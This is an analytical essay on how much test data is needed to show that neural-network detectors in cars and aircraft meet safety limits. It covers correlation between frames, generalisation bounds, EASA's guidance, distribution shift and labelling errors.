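In October 2026, Patel and Jung showed in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* how much the choice of unit can change a study's conclusions. They trained car detectors on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Each detector combines four neural networks and rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The study's limit applies to the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames, and not to misses.

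Patel and Jung select the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another, with an error probability of 0.05. By the zero-miss formula, selecting a threshold for a limit of 0.01 takes at least 299 independent units. The test can wrongly find that the limit is met or wrongly find that it is exceeded, so they allow an error probability of 0.025 for each. This raises the minimum for the test to 368 units. For a limit of 0.001, selection alone takes at least 2,995 units.

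The nuScenes validation set contains 6,019 frames from 150 recorded sequences of about 20 seconds each, and the KITTI set contains 3,769 frames from 45 sequences. Both datasets reach the minimum sample size for a miss-rate limit of 0.01 if each frame counts as one sample, but not if each sequence does. Neither reaches the minimum for a limit of 0.001 by either count.

The study then moves thresholds between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets. Each test has three possible results: the limit is met, the limit is exceeded, or the data are insufficient to decide. Of 240 outcomes, 168 were decided when each frame counted as one sample, but only 5 when each sequence did. All 5 were on nuScenes and met a lenient limit of 0.1, which Patel and Jung had included only for exploration. The 240 outcomes aren't separate findings, because they include five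 random divisions of the same recordings.

Another run kept each sequence together when dividing the data but still counted frames as units. The limits most consistently found to be exceeded in earlier frame counts were exceeded again. The difference between 168 and 5 therefore comes mainly from the number of units the test counts, not from keeping sequences together.

When each frame counts as one sample, the results show that thresholds moved to another distance or dataset could exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.01, a threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI exceeded it in all five random divisions of the data. One change of distance exceeded it in one division, and another did in three. Where a moved threshold still met the 0.01 limit, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections, so Patel and Jung call for a separate target for missed objects. When each sequence counts as one sample,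 the data don't show that any moved threshold exceeded its limit. The frame-based findings are a good reason to collect more data, but their stated confidence doesn't hold.

Patel and Jung recommend counting sequences unless someone shows that the frames are independent. This seems right for a safety claim, because counting too many units can let a bad detector pass, while counting too few only makes the test longer. Even sequences may be too small a unit, because some nuScenes sequences come from the same continuous drive and share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

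### The independence assumption in the 6-of-12 rule

Correlation also affects the limit of 0.124, which assumes that the 12 images in the voting rule are independent. As Pai concedes, the images form a correlated time series, and the network has no memory of earlier images, so similar images tend to produce similar results.

Pai nevertheless argues that the requirements are valid. Random behaviour lies between the best case, where the network always recognises the sign, and the worst case, where it always misses it. The requirements follow mathematically from the safety objective under random behaviour, so they meet the objective "by construction", and any real detector that meets or exceeds the requirements will meet the objective too. The independence assumption is only for setting the requirements. To verify them, the developer must use realistic, correlated data and can't rely on the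 binomial model.

The argument works for one of the ten requirements, which directly limits the probability of failing to confirm a sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If a realistic test shows that a detector meets this requirement, it doesn't matter how Pai derived the others. But a detector can meet the requirements on the per-image miss rate without meeting this one.

Suppose a detector misses one sign in ten in all 12 of its images and finds the other nine signs in every image. Its per-image miss rate is 0.1, exactly the design target, but the system fails on one approach in ten, which is 500 times as often as the objective allows. If it missed one sign in 20 in this way, its measured miss rate would be about 5%, so it would almost certainly pass the test of 26,393 images while failing 250 times as often as the objective allows. Even with realistic data, a tester who calculates only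 the per-image rate won't see the problem. A strict limit of 0.187 on the miss ratio in every sequence would reveal it, but would also reject detectors that comfortably meet the objective.

The per-image miss rate alone does not determine how often the system fails, because failures also depend on how the misses are distributed across approaches. A detector with a rate of 0.1 misses the sign in 1.2 of 12 images on average. If the misses are spread evenly, no approach has the seven misses that prevent confirmation, and the system never fails. If they always come in groups of exactly seven, the system fails on 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches. Guaranteeing the objective without any assumption about correlation would require a per-image miss rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/12, or about 0.00012, which is roughly a thousand times stricter than the 0.124 that is enough if misses are independent.

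Even slight correlation has a large effect. For a simple model, suppose that some signs are harder to see than others, so each approach has its own miss probability. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1, and the images are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Chance of not confirming a sign | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
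| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 363 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

In this model, a correlation just above 0.01 is enough by itself to reach the limit set by the objective. The exact figures depend on the beta distribution, but the correlation between images taken a tenth of a second apart is almost certainly much higher.

Salay and colleagues also assume that misses in different frames are independent, in their case for a LiDAR detector that must find a stopped car ahead. A crash requires at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames. For uncrowded scenes, they put the per-frame miss probability at no more than 0.067, and the binomial formula then gives a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for that many misses. They acknowledge that the assumption suits only typical cars, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames too. If one stopped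 car in 1,000 were this unusual, the probability would be nearly 90 times the calculated value.

Detectors sometimes miss an object completely. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017), an analysis of methods for following several objects in video, found that up to 18% of the objects' paths had no detection in any frame. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but the sign detector's objective allows only one failure in 5,000 approaches.

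### Testing whole approaches

The developer can avoid the problem by testing the objective directly. Each approach then counts as one sample, and the system fails if it doesn't confirm the sign during that approach. The zero-miss formula gives 14,978 independent approaches without a failure for a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. At two signs per flight, that takes about 7,500 flights and produces about 180,000 images.

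Pai's 26,393 images have to be independent, and the simplest way to achieve that is to take one image from each of 26,393 approaches. Testing whole approaches directly, at the same 99.9% confidence, takes 34,536 approaches, only about 30% more. The direct test requires no assumption about how images within an approach are correlated, and it tests the voting rule together with the network. The exact binomial calculation would reduce the per-image test to about 6,500 independent images, but that test would still establish only a per-image rate.

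Taking 12 images from each of about 2,200 approaches would supply the 26,393 images but would not be enough for the direct test. Even if the system confirmed the sign on every approach, this would show with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below about 0.0014, which is nearly seven times the objective.

A system well within the objective can easily fail the direct test. With independent images and a per-image miss rate of 0.1, the system would fail on 1 in 20,000 approaches, but it would have only a 47% chance of completing all 14,978 approaches without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the chance of passing to about two thirds but requires about 23,700 approaches. To have a 90% chance of passing the shorter test, the system would need a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per approach.

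Software engineers already use such tests for systems that must respond to occasional demands, such as the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) calls black-box testing of the whole system the standard way to bound its probability of failure on demand, and notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing. For the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, assessors used a target of 10⁻⁴ for this probability. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), demonstrating this with classical statistics takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. The sign detector's 14,978 approaches fall within that range.

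Testing a whole system can be impractical if its parts aren't all ready at the same time. This should be a smaller problem for the sign detector, because the developer can record the approaches first and run the video through the network and the voting rule later.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) stresses that tests must match operation, so the approaches need to include different airports, weather and times of day in realistic proportions. Repeated approaches to the same sign may be correlated, for instance if a bush partly hides the sign. If the developer films about 150 signs 100 times each, and the correlation between approaches to the same sign is only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The 14,978 approaches are then equivalent to about 2,500 independent ones, so filming more signs is more useful than filming the same signs more often.

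## Bounding the gap between training and test performance

Filming thousands of separate approaches for a test is expensive, but the developer has usually already labelled many images for training, and counting the detector's misses on those adds almost no expense. The training images could also serve as evidence if the developer knew how far the miss rate in service could exceed the miss rate in training. Statisticians have worked on bounds for this gap since the 1970s, and European aviation regulators ask for them in their guidance, but for large neural networks the bounds are still too weak to replace a test.

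### Training error, test error and the gap

The training error is the share of training images on which the finished detector misses the sign. The test error is the same share for the test images, which is the measured miss rate from the earlier sections. The developer finds both by counting. The generalisation error is unknown, and so is the generalisation gap, which is the generalisation error minus the training error.

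What counts as an error depends on the loss, a number that grades each answer. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training algorithms usually minimise a smoother loss, because a tiny change to the parameters rarely changes the number of misses, but a safety claim is about misses. The generalisation error is the average loss over all images x and correct answers y, weighted by how often they occur:

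Σ loss(x, y) · Pr(x, y)

Every image with a sign has the same correct answer, so the zero-one loss depends only on the image and equals the m(x) of the first section. Summing Pr(x, y) over y gives Pr(x), so the generalisation error is Σ m(x) · Pr(x), or p. Pai proves this for binary classifiers in general, and therefore places the limit of 0.124 on the generalisation error. This error equals the miss probability only because images without a sign are left out. Over all images, it would also include false alarms.

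Suppose the sign detector misses 2% of its training images and 10% of 26,393 independent test images. The 2% has no statistical uncertainty because the developer has checked every training image. With 99.9% confidence, p lies between 0.088 and 0.112, so the gap lies between 0.068 and 0.092. A test that bounds p therefore also bounds the gap, without extra data.

The gap is useful only for getting from the training error to p, because a small gap doesn't make a detector safe. A detector that misses 15% of its training images and 16% of images in service has a gap of only 0.01 but exceeds the limit. Another that misses none of its training images and 10% of images in service has a gap of 0.10 but meets the limit.

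### Why the formula fails on training data

Pai applies Hoeffding's formula for a single fixed detector, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), to the generalisation gap and suggests that it can give the size of both the training and test sets.

This is correct for the test set. The training error is fixed once training ends, so subtracting it from the test error estimates the gap exactly as accurately as the test error estimates the true error rate. The n in the formula is the number of test images.

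The formula is wrong for the training set, as an extreme example shows. A detector could store all 26,393 of its training images and report a sign only when the camera delivers an exact copy of one of them. Its training error is 0. In service the camera practically never delivers such a copy, so the detector misses every sign and the gap is 1. According to the formula, a gap above 0.012 should occur with at most one training set in 1,000, but this detector has a gap of 1 with every training set.

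Hoeffding's inequality assumes that each image is a new trial of a detector that was fixed beforehand. A trained detector depends on all of its training images, so its results on them are neither independent of each other nor typical of new images. Pai mentions both Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which can correct for this, but the published formula omits the union bound's term.

More training images usually produce a better detector, but the developer can't use this formula to calculate how many are enough. Instead, developers typically train on increasing amounts of data and watch how the error on separate images falls.

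### Counting the possible detectors

The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. To use it here, suppose the developer could list, before seeing any of the data, every detector that training might produce, and let H be the number of detectors on the list.

1. Each detector on the list is fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The probability that its miss rate on the data is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
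2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one of the H detectors is at most 2H · e^(−2nε²).
3. If it happens to none of them, all H measured rates are accurate to within ε. The detector that training selects is on the list, so its measured rate is accurate too, however the algorithm selected it.

Keeping the probability in step 2 at or below δ requires

n ≥ ln(2H/δ) / (2ε²)

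The required number of images grows with the logarithm of H, the number of possible detectors, so considering many more detectors requires relatively few extra images. With Pai's values, ε = 0.012 and δ = 10⁻³, each doubling of H adds about 2,407 images.

| Possible detectors H | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26,393 |
| 100 | 42,383 |
| 1 million | 74,363 |
| 2³², the settings of one 32-bit parameter | 103,409 |
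| All settings of a million 32-bit parameters | about 77 billion |

A computer stores each parameter of a network in a fixed number of bits, often 32, so the number of possible networks is finite. But a million 32-bit parameters take up 32 million bits, and each bit doubles the number of possible networks. Collecting 77 billion images would take more than 38 billion flights if each flight approached two signs and each approach supplied one independent image. With 100,000 training images, a developer could cover a choice among about 2³⁰ detectors, fewer than the 2³² that a single 32-bit parameter allows.

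### Choosing among candidates on one test set

The same formula applies when a developer uses test data to choose between finished networks. Developers usually train several networks with different settings, such as the number of layers, and keep the best. If they choose using the test set, the chosen network's measured miss rate tends to be too low, because that network may have scored best partly by luck.

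With a small test set, the effect can be large. Suppose that 100 candidates all have a true miss rate of 0.124 and the developer tests them on 1,000 images. Each candidate has about a 1% chance of meeting the design target by missing 100 images or fewer. If the candidates' misses were independent, the chance that at least one would meet the target would be almost two in three. Real candidates tend to miss the same difficult images, which lowers this chance, but it is hard to know by how much. The union bound holds however their misses are related.

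The developer needs 42,383 images to guarantee a tolerance of 0.012 for whichever of the 100 candidates is selected, compared with 26,393 for a single detector. The exact binomial calculation reduces these numbers to about 12,300 and 6,500.

A developer who has only 26,393 images can still compare the 100 candidates by accepting a tolerance of about 0.0152. If the best candidate misses 10% of the images, its true miss rate is at most 0.1152 instead of 0.112. At that rate, the voting rule fails to confirm a sign with a probability of 1.26 × 10⁻⁴, which is 63% of the safety objective instead of about half. The comparison leaves less reserve, but a single detector at the limit still has at most a 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of passing a test of this size. The chance that any of 100 such detectors passes is therefore at most 6 × 10⁻¹².

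It usually takes fewer images to choose the winner on separate data, called a validation set, and use the test set only once. With 5,000 validation images and 26,393 test images, the total is 31,393 instead of 42,383. The validation set needs no statistical guarantee, because a poor choice only lowers the chance of passing the test.

EASA's 2024 guidance follows this order. The developer trains a model, evaluates it on the validation set, and repeats this with different settings or a different type of model until performance is good enough. The developer uses the test set only after that. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call the wording of an earlier report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean "somewhat misleading" on this point and explain that the repeated rounds of training and validation don't involve the test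 set. They allow testing several models on the same test set, but only under careful control, since it can otherwise invalidate the guarantees.

### Testing again after a failure

When a detector fails its test, the developer will probably retrain it and want to test it again. Whether the old test images are still usable depends on what the developer learned from them.

If the developer learns only that the detector failed, and the retraining uses nothing else from the test, only one second detector is possible, so H is 2. If the developer also learns the number of misses, each possible count could lead to a different second detector, so H is one more than the number of possible counts. The table gives the number of images needed to allow one retest on the same set, again with ε = 0.012 and δ = 10⁻³.

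| What the developer learns from the failed test | Possible detectors H | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the detector failed | 2 | 28,799 |
| The miss rate, rounded to a whole percentage | 102 | 42,451 |
| The exact number of misses | about 65,000 | about 64,900 |
| Which images the detector missed | at least 2ⁿ | no number is enough |

In the last row, H grows so fast with n that adding images never satisfies the formula. In principle, the developer could build a second detector that memorises the correct answers to the test.

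These are worst cases, and a developer who fixes an ordinary bug after seeing the exact number of misses is unlikely to fit the test set so closely. But after a failure, developers most want to see the missed images, because they show what to fix. Anyone who studies those images or adds them to the training data should collect a new test set. EASA also warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set.

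Even if the second test uses new images, the allowed error probability must cover both tests. Splitting 10⁻³ evenly between them takes 28,799 images for each, or 57,598 in total if the first detector fails. That is fewer than the 64,900 needed to reuse one set safely after learning the exact number of misses. Kaindl and Kramer's proposal to keep retraining until the error bound is low enough likewise requires a new test set and a share of δ for every round.

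### The VC dimension

The figure of 77 billion is so high partly because the union bound counts every setting of the parameters separately, even when two settings give the same answer for every image. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to count distinct patterns of answers instead.

A very simple detector might report a sign whenever the share of red pixels in an image exceeds a threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the union bound doesn't apply directly. But when n images are lined up by their share of red, each threshold splits the row at one of only n + 1 places. The detector can therefore produce only n + 1 patterns of output on those images, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible without any restriction.

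The VC dimension, d, measures this for any family of models. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For the red-pixel detector it is 1, because with two images no threshold can report a sign only in the less red one. Once n is larger than d, the number of patterns grows only like a power of n, so its logarithm grows slowly. EASA gives the following version of the resulting bound:

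gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training images. The bound holds for any training algorithm and any distribution of images, and the developer can calculate it before training. A tolerance of 0.012 requires about 83,500 training images for each unit of VC dimension when d is large. A family of networks with a VC dimension of one million would need 83.5 billion images, and the VC dimension of a deep network usually exceeds its number of parameters. For such a network, the bound therefore does not improve on the simple count.

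With a million training images and a VC dimension of one million, the formula gives a gap of less than 0.83, so a detector that makes no mistakes on its training images would have a miss probability of less than 83%. With ten million images, the limit is still 55%. The bound is weak because it must also cover the worst network in the family, such as one that memorises its training data, even if the training algorithm would never produce it.

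### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Another approach is to take account of which network the training actually produced. The union bound splits δ equally among all the networks on the list, but the developer could instead give larger shares to networks that are easy to describe. Suppose that the developer chooses a method of compression before seeing the data, and that it can describe a certain network in b bits. That network gets a share of δ · 2⁻ᵇ. For any code in which no complete description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. The required number of training images is then

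n ≥ (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

The bound still requires 2,407 images per bit, but only the bits of the compressed network count. If the million-parameter network shrank to 1% of its original size, or 320,000 bits, the number of images required would fall from 77 billion to about 770 million. With a million images and the same tolerance, the compressed network would have to fit into about 50 bytes.

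A detector that makes no mistakes on its training images has a further advantage. Its miss probability may then be anywhere up to 0.124, so a tolerance of 0.012 is needlessly strict, and the zero-miss formula can replace Hoeffding's. For b bits it becomes

n ≥ (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − p′))

The uncompressed network now needs about 168 million images instead of 77 billion, and the compressed one needs about 1.7 million, which is no longer absurd for a large company. However, the guarantee covers only the compressed network, so that network must get every training image right and be the one installed in the aircraft. An ordinary test can support the same claim with the same confidence using 53 images, if the network misses none of them.

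PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single networks to whole groups. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior P, which assigns a probability to every possible network. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, concentrated on networks that do well on the training images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q then satisfies

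average p ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, which here measures how far the developer had to move from the prior to fit the data. If P is spread equally over H networks and Q selects one, the relative entropy is ln H, and the bound is almost the same as the union bound. It improves on the union bound when many similar networks perform equally well. Suppose each 32-bit parameter needs only 4 bits of precision and the other 28 hardly affect the answers. Q can then spread over all values of those 28 bits, and the relative entropy falls to an eighth of ln H.

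The bound has two drawbacks for a safety case. It covers a detector that draws a new random network from Q for each image, while an aircraft would normally carry one fixed network. The bound also depends heavily on the prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* shows that a useful guarantee is possible only if the prior already gives enough weight to networks that perform well. With a million images and a tolerance of 0.012, this weight has to be at least about 10⁻¹¹⁹. Even such a small weight can be hard to reach. If the prior treats a million parameters independently, each would have to fall in an acceptable range with a probability of about 99.97%.

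Researchers often get around this by training on one part of the data, centring the prior on the result, and calculating the bound from the other part. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the second part, and it can be much tighter. But the second part then serves much the same purpose as a test set.

All of these bounds also require the training images to be independent draws from the conditions in use. Developers often add images of rare conditions and altered copies of existing images, which can improve the detector but violate this requirement. A separate test set lets them choose the training data freely.

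### How tight the bounds are in practice

EASA expected to refine its guidance on generalisation bounds with help from a two-year research project on the approval of machine learning, which reported mixed results in May 2024. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues first tried a selection of bounds on miniature models with small datasets, then applied them to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

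Some of the bounds on the gap were precise for moderately sized networks, but the computed bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. The effect of a network's architecture also varied between bounds, so results for one method didn't carry over to others. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters even had better values for networks that generalised worse. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulations and analysis of the errors.

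Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still regard the bounds from statistical learning theory as too loose for large networks. They don't need these bounds for their own collision-avoidance networks, because the inputs form a finite grid and they can check every point on it, which is impossible for camera images.

A bound that is far too loose for a safety case can still be scientifically interesting. If a network has far more parameters than training images, even a guarantee that it misses fewer than half of new objects would show that it has learned something general. The sign detector needs a guaranteed miss rate of 12.4%, with a tolerance of one or two percentage points, which a direct test on a few thousand images provides.

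### What European guidance asks for

EASA's interest in these bounds dates from its first joint report with Daedalean in 2020. EASA called that report a first major step towards "learning assurance", a version of development assurance for components that learn from data. In slides presenting the work, EASA described a guarantee of generalisation as a crucial characteristic of learning assurance.

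EASA's 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, turns this into two objectives. The applicant should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" under LM-04 and verify them with the test set under LM-14. EASA defines a bound as a statement that, over repeated draws of the training set, the gap is smaller than ε with a probability above 1 − δ. Issue 02 presents VC bounds as an example and mentions compression as a way to get stronger bounds.

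EASA then concedes that for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data". Until sharper ones are available, applicants can use bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity. But according to EASA, these need a large test set in addition to the training set. Pai's calculation for the sign detector is such a bound, so it seems to be an acceptable way to meet LM-04 if its 26,393 images are test images.

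LM-14 is a weak check when a bound is loose. If the VC formula gives a gap of less than 0.83 and the measured gap is 0.08, the result is consistent with the bound, but so would be the result for almost any detector. Objective LM-09 is more useful for safety. Under it, the applicant measures final performance on the test set and feeds the result back into the safety assessment, where the applicant can compare it with a limit such as 0.124.

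In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which renumbers the objectives. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, which calls for a bound a priori (before training), and SU-LM-14, which calls for one a posteriori (after training). They think the a priori objective can't be met for large networks with current theory.

The split separates two tasks that LM-04 had combined. Before training, a developer knows the type of network and the amount of data, which is enough to calculate a VC bound. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds are usually tighter, but their values depend on the trained network. The developer can therefore use only the weakest kind of bound for the a priori objective. An ordinary test can meet the a posteriori objective. For the sign detector, it would be more useful to calculate the size of the test set before training, since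 Hoeffding's formula gives that without any knowledge of the network.

None of this is binding yet. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA's consultation page lists the document as a proposal. EASA has also proposed AI regulations in response to the EU's AI Act, and these contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In 2025 Pai described their work as unpublished, and in 2026 Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming.

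## When the test inputs differ from the inputs in use

The bounds in the previous sections assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error, which is the chance difference between the measured miss rate and the true miss rate on the distribution the test images came from. If that distribution has a different mix of conditions from the one in service, testing more images narrows the bound on the miss rate under the test conditions but doesn't bound the miss rate in service.

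The toy detector in the first section had a miss probability of 0.05 at airport A and 0.16 at the snowier airport B. If it missed 5% of 26,393 images from A, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.054. That bound is correct for A, but the true rate at B is about three times as high, and testing more images from A would not reveal this.

Opinion researchers have seen the same problem in a large survey. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined an online survey with about 250,000 responses per week. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, but by May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 points.

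An identity by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews, explains how this happens:

measured average − true average = r · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and r is the correlation between an item's value and its presence in the sample. Suppose a fleet will take 10 million images of signs and the developer tests 26,393 of them. If difficult images are slightly less likely to end up in the test, so that r is −0.004, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.124 will have a measured rate of about 0.1. Random sampling would typically keep r within about 0.0003 of zero.

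### Inputs outside the tested scope

Kläs and colleagues show how to account for differences between test inputs and inputs in use. Their stop-sign recogniser must have a miss rate below 0.002, shown with 99.99% confidence. It passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images, but only if the car stays on public roads in Germany and those roads don't change.

In practice, a driver may cross the border into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the recogniser misses every such sign. If p_out is the share of inputs outside the scope and p_test is the upper bound from the test, then

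overall miss probability ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out) + p_out

With p_out = 0.0005, the test must show that the miss probability is at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. By the exact binomial calculation, the detector can then miss at most 106 of 100,000 images, so the measured miss rate can be only slightly more than half the original limit.

The share of 0.0005 comes from records of where vehicles have driven, the rate at which signs have changed in the past, and expert judgement. The share also grows with time, so a test result eventually stops supporting the claim. A result of 106 misses supports the claim only until p_out reaches 0.0005, while a result of 64 misses supports it until about 0.001. If p_out reaches 0.002, no test result can support the claim.

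*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) supplements expert judgement with a statistical estimate of how much of the input in use falls into conditions with too few recorded examples. It builds on the Good–Turing method, which uses the number of conditions seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next input falls into an unseen condition. If 5 of 10,000 recorded approaches each showed a combination of conditions that no other approach did, the chance that the next approach shows a new combination is about 0.0005. The estimate covers conditions that are rare today, but not future changes such as a redesigned sign.

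If 0.0005 of the aircraft sign detector's inputs were out of scope, the limit per image would fall only from 0.124 to 0.1236. But if those inputs made up whole approaches, they alone would cause two and a half times as many failures as the objective allows.

### Warnings at run time

A miss does less harm if a second program monitors the recogniser and warns when a result is doubtful, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. Kläs and colleagues therefore count only misses without a warning as safety violations.

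In their example, the recogniser misses about 200 of the 100,000 signs, and the monitor gives a warning for 85 of these misses (42.5%). With so few misses, the lower 99.99% confidence bound is only about 30%. The limit in test rises to (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.0021.

The car can also check its position by GPS. If half of the out-of-scope inputs come from foreign roads and the check catches 99% of those, it removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope share, and the limit rises to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues are much more sceptical of programs that try to recognise any kind of unfamiliar input. They recommend such programs as a last line of defence and leave them out of the calculation. Developers can measure how often such a program raises a false alarm, but not how often it catches out-of-scope inputs, because they have no representative sample of those.

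Their treatment of warnings has a small flaw. It combines a bound on misses with a bound on warnings, and each can be wrong with a probability of 0.0001. By the union bound, the combined claim has a confidence of only 99.98%. It would be simpler to run the recogniser and monitor together and count the misses without a warning. The test then permits 106 such misses. If the monitor catches 42.5% of misses, that allows about 184 in total, compared with 161 under the two-bound method. Neither method penalises false warnings, so the developer needs a separate limit on them.

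### Wrong labels

The test also depends on people having labelled the images correctly. Images that are hard to label are often hard for the recogniser too, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that every wrong label hides a miss:

true miss probability ≤ miss probability according to the labels + share of wrong labels

The table gives each limit after subtracting 0.001, the fraction of labels assumed to be wrong. It also gives the number of misses that an exact binomial test permits in 100,000 images.

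| What the calculation includes | Limit in test | Permitted misses | Limit with wrong labels | Permitted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope inputs | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| The above and warnings | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| The above and the GPS check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

(Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149 and fewer than 64 misses, which is one miss stricter than the exact calculation.) In the second row, one wrong label in 1,000 cuts the permitted misses by three quarters.

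Real datasets can be much worse than that. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four widely used datasets relabelled, with at least 11 people judging each object. The most common error in the old labels was a missing object. Even when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing ones amounted to 2.4% to 7.3% of the number originally labelled. Experts found that the new labels still lacked 3.8% to 11.6% of all visible objects.

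Signs that the labellers overlook are especially harmful to a test for misses, because the test never counts them. Suppose the test shows that the sign detector misses labelled signs with probability at most 0.112. If the detector misses every overlooked sign, its overall miss probability is guaranteed to be at most 0.124 only if the labellers overlooked no more than about 1.35% of all signs.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, demonstrate a method that automatically flags suspicious traffic-sign labels for a person to check and correct. This should help, but Penquitt and colleagues found that, in object detection, automatic methods that do well on artificial label errors do poorly on real ones. For No Entry signs, a surveyed map of the airport might be a better check, because it shows where a sign should be visible even if the labeller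 missed it.

### Adding up the conditions

If the test has the wrong mix of conditions but includes all of them, the developer can correct the mix afterwards. The overall miss probability is a weighted sum:

p = Σ π_c · p_c

Here π_c is the share of inputs in use that belong to condition c, and p_c is the miss probability in that condition. Every input must belong to exactly one condition. *The missing link* splits the error rate of a car's perception system in this way. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a continuous version for a runway detector, weighting simulated images by how likely each distance and angle of approach is.

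The following shares and miss probabilities are invented for the sign detector.

| Condition | Share in use | Miss probability | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0320 |
| Rainy day | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0120 |
| Dry night | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.0084 |
| Rainy night | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| **Overall** | **1.00** | | **0.0584** |

The overall miss rate of 0.0584 is less than half the limit of 0.124, although the detector misses most images on rainy nights. If every image had the same 0.0584 probability of being missed, independently of the others, the 6-of-12 voting rule would fail about 1.4 times in a million approaches. But on rainy nights it fails on 67% of approaches, even if the images within each approach are independent. Rainy nights account for 1% of approaches, so the system fails on about 0.67% of all approaches, 33 times as often as the objective allows.

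A developer who knows how often each condition occurs in use can collect a larger share of test images from rare conditions, then weight each condition's results by its share in use. With 1,000 images from each of the four conditions, the detector would miss about 21.5% of the test images, but the weighted estimate would still be 5.8%. The correction works only if the images within each condition are typical of it, so a thousand images of drizzle wouldn't represent all rainy nights.

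### Demonstrating the limit in ten conditions

A detector that meets the limit in every condition also meets it in any mix of them, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. The developer then doesn't need to know each condition's share, but has to run a full test in each one. The next table assumes ten conditions and divides δ equally among them.

| Test for the sign detector | Images for one overall test | Images per condition | Total for ten conditions |
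|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.124, no misses, 95% confidence | 23 | 41 | 410 |
| Limit 0.124, no misses, 99.9% confidence | 53 | 70 | 700 |
| At most 0.112 with 10% misses, 99.9%, exact | about 6,500 | about 9,400 | about 94,000 |
| At most 0.112 with 10% misses, 99.9%, Hoeffding | 26,393 | 34,388 | 343,880 |

Dividing δ by ten increases the number of images each test needs by only 30% to 80%. Most of the increase in the total comes from running ten tests. Finding the images may be even harder than testing on them. If 1% of sign images come from rainy nights, collecting 9,400 rainy-night images in ordinary operation means recording about 940,000 sign images.

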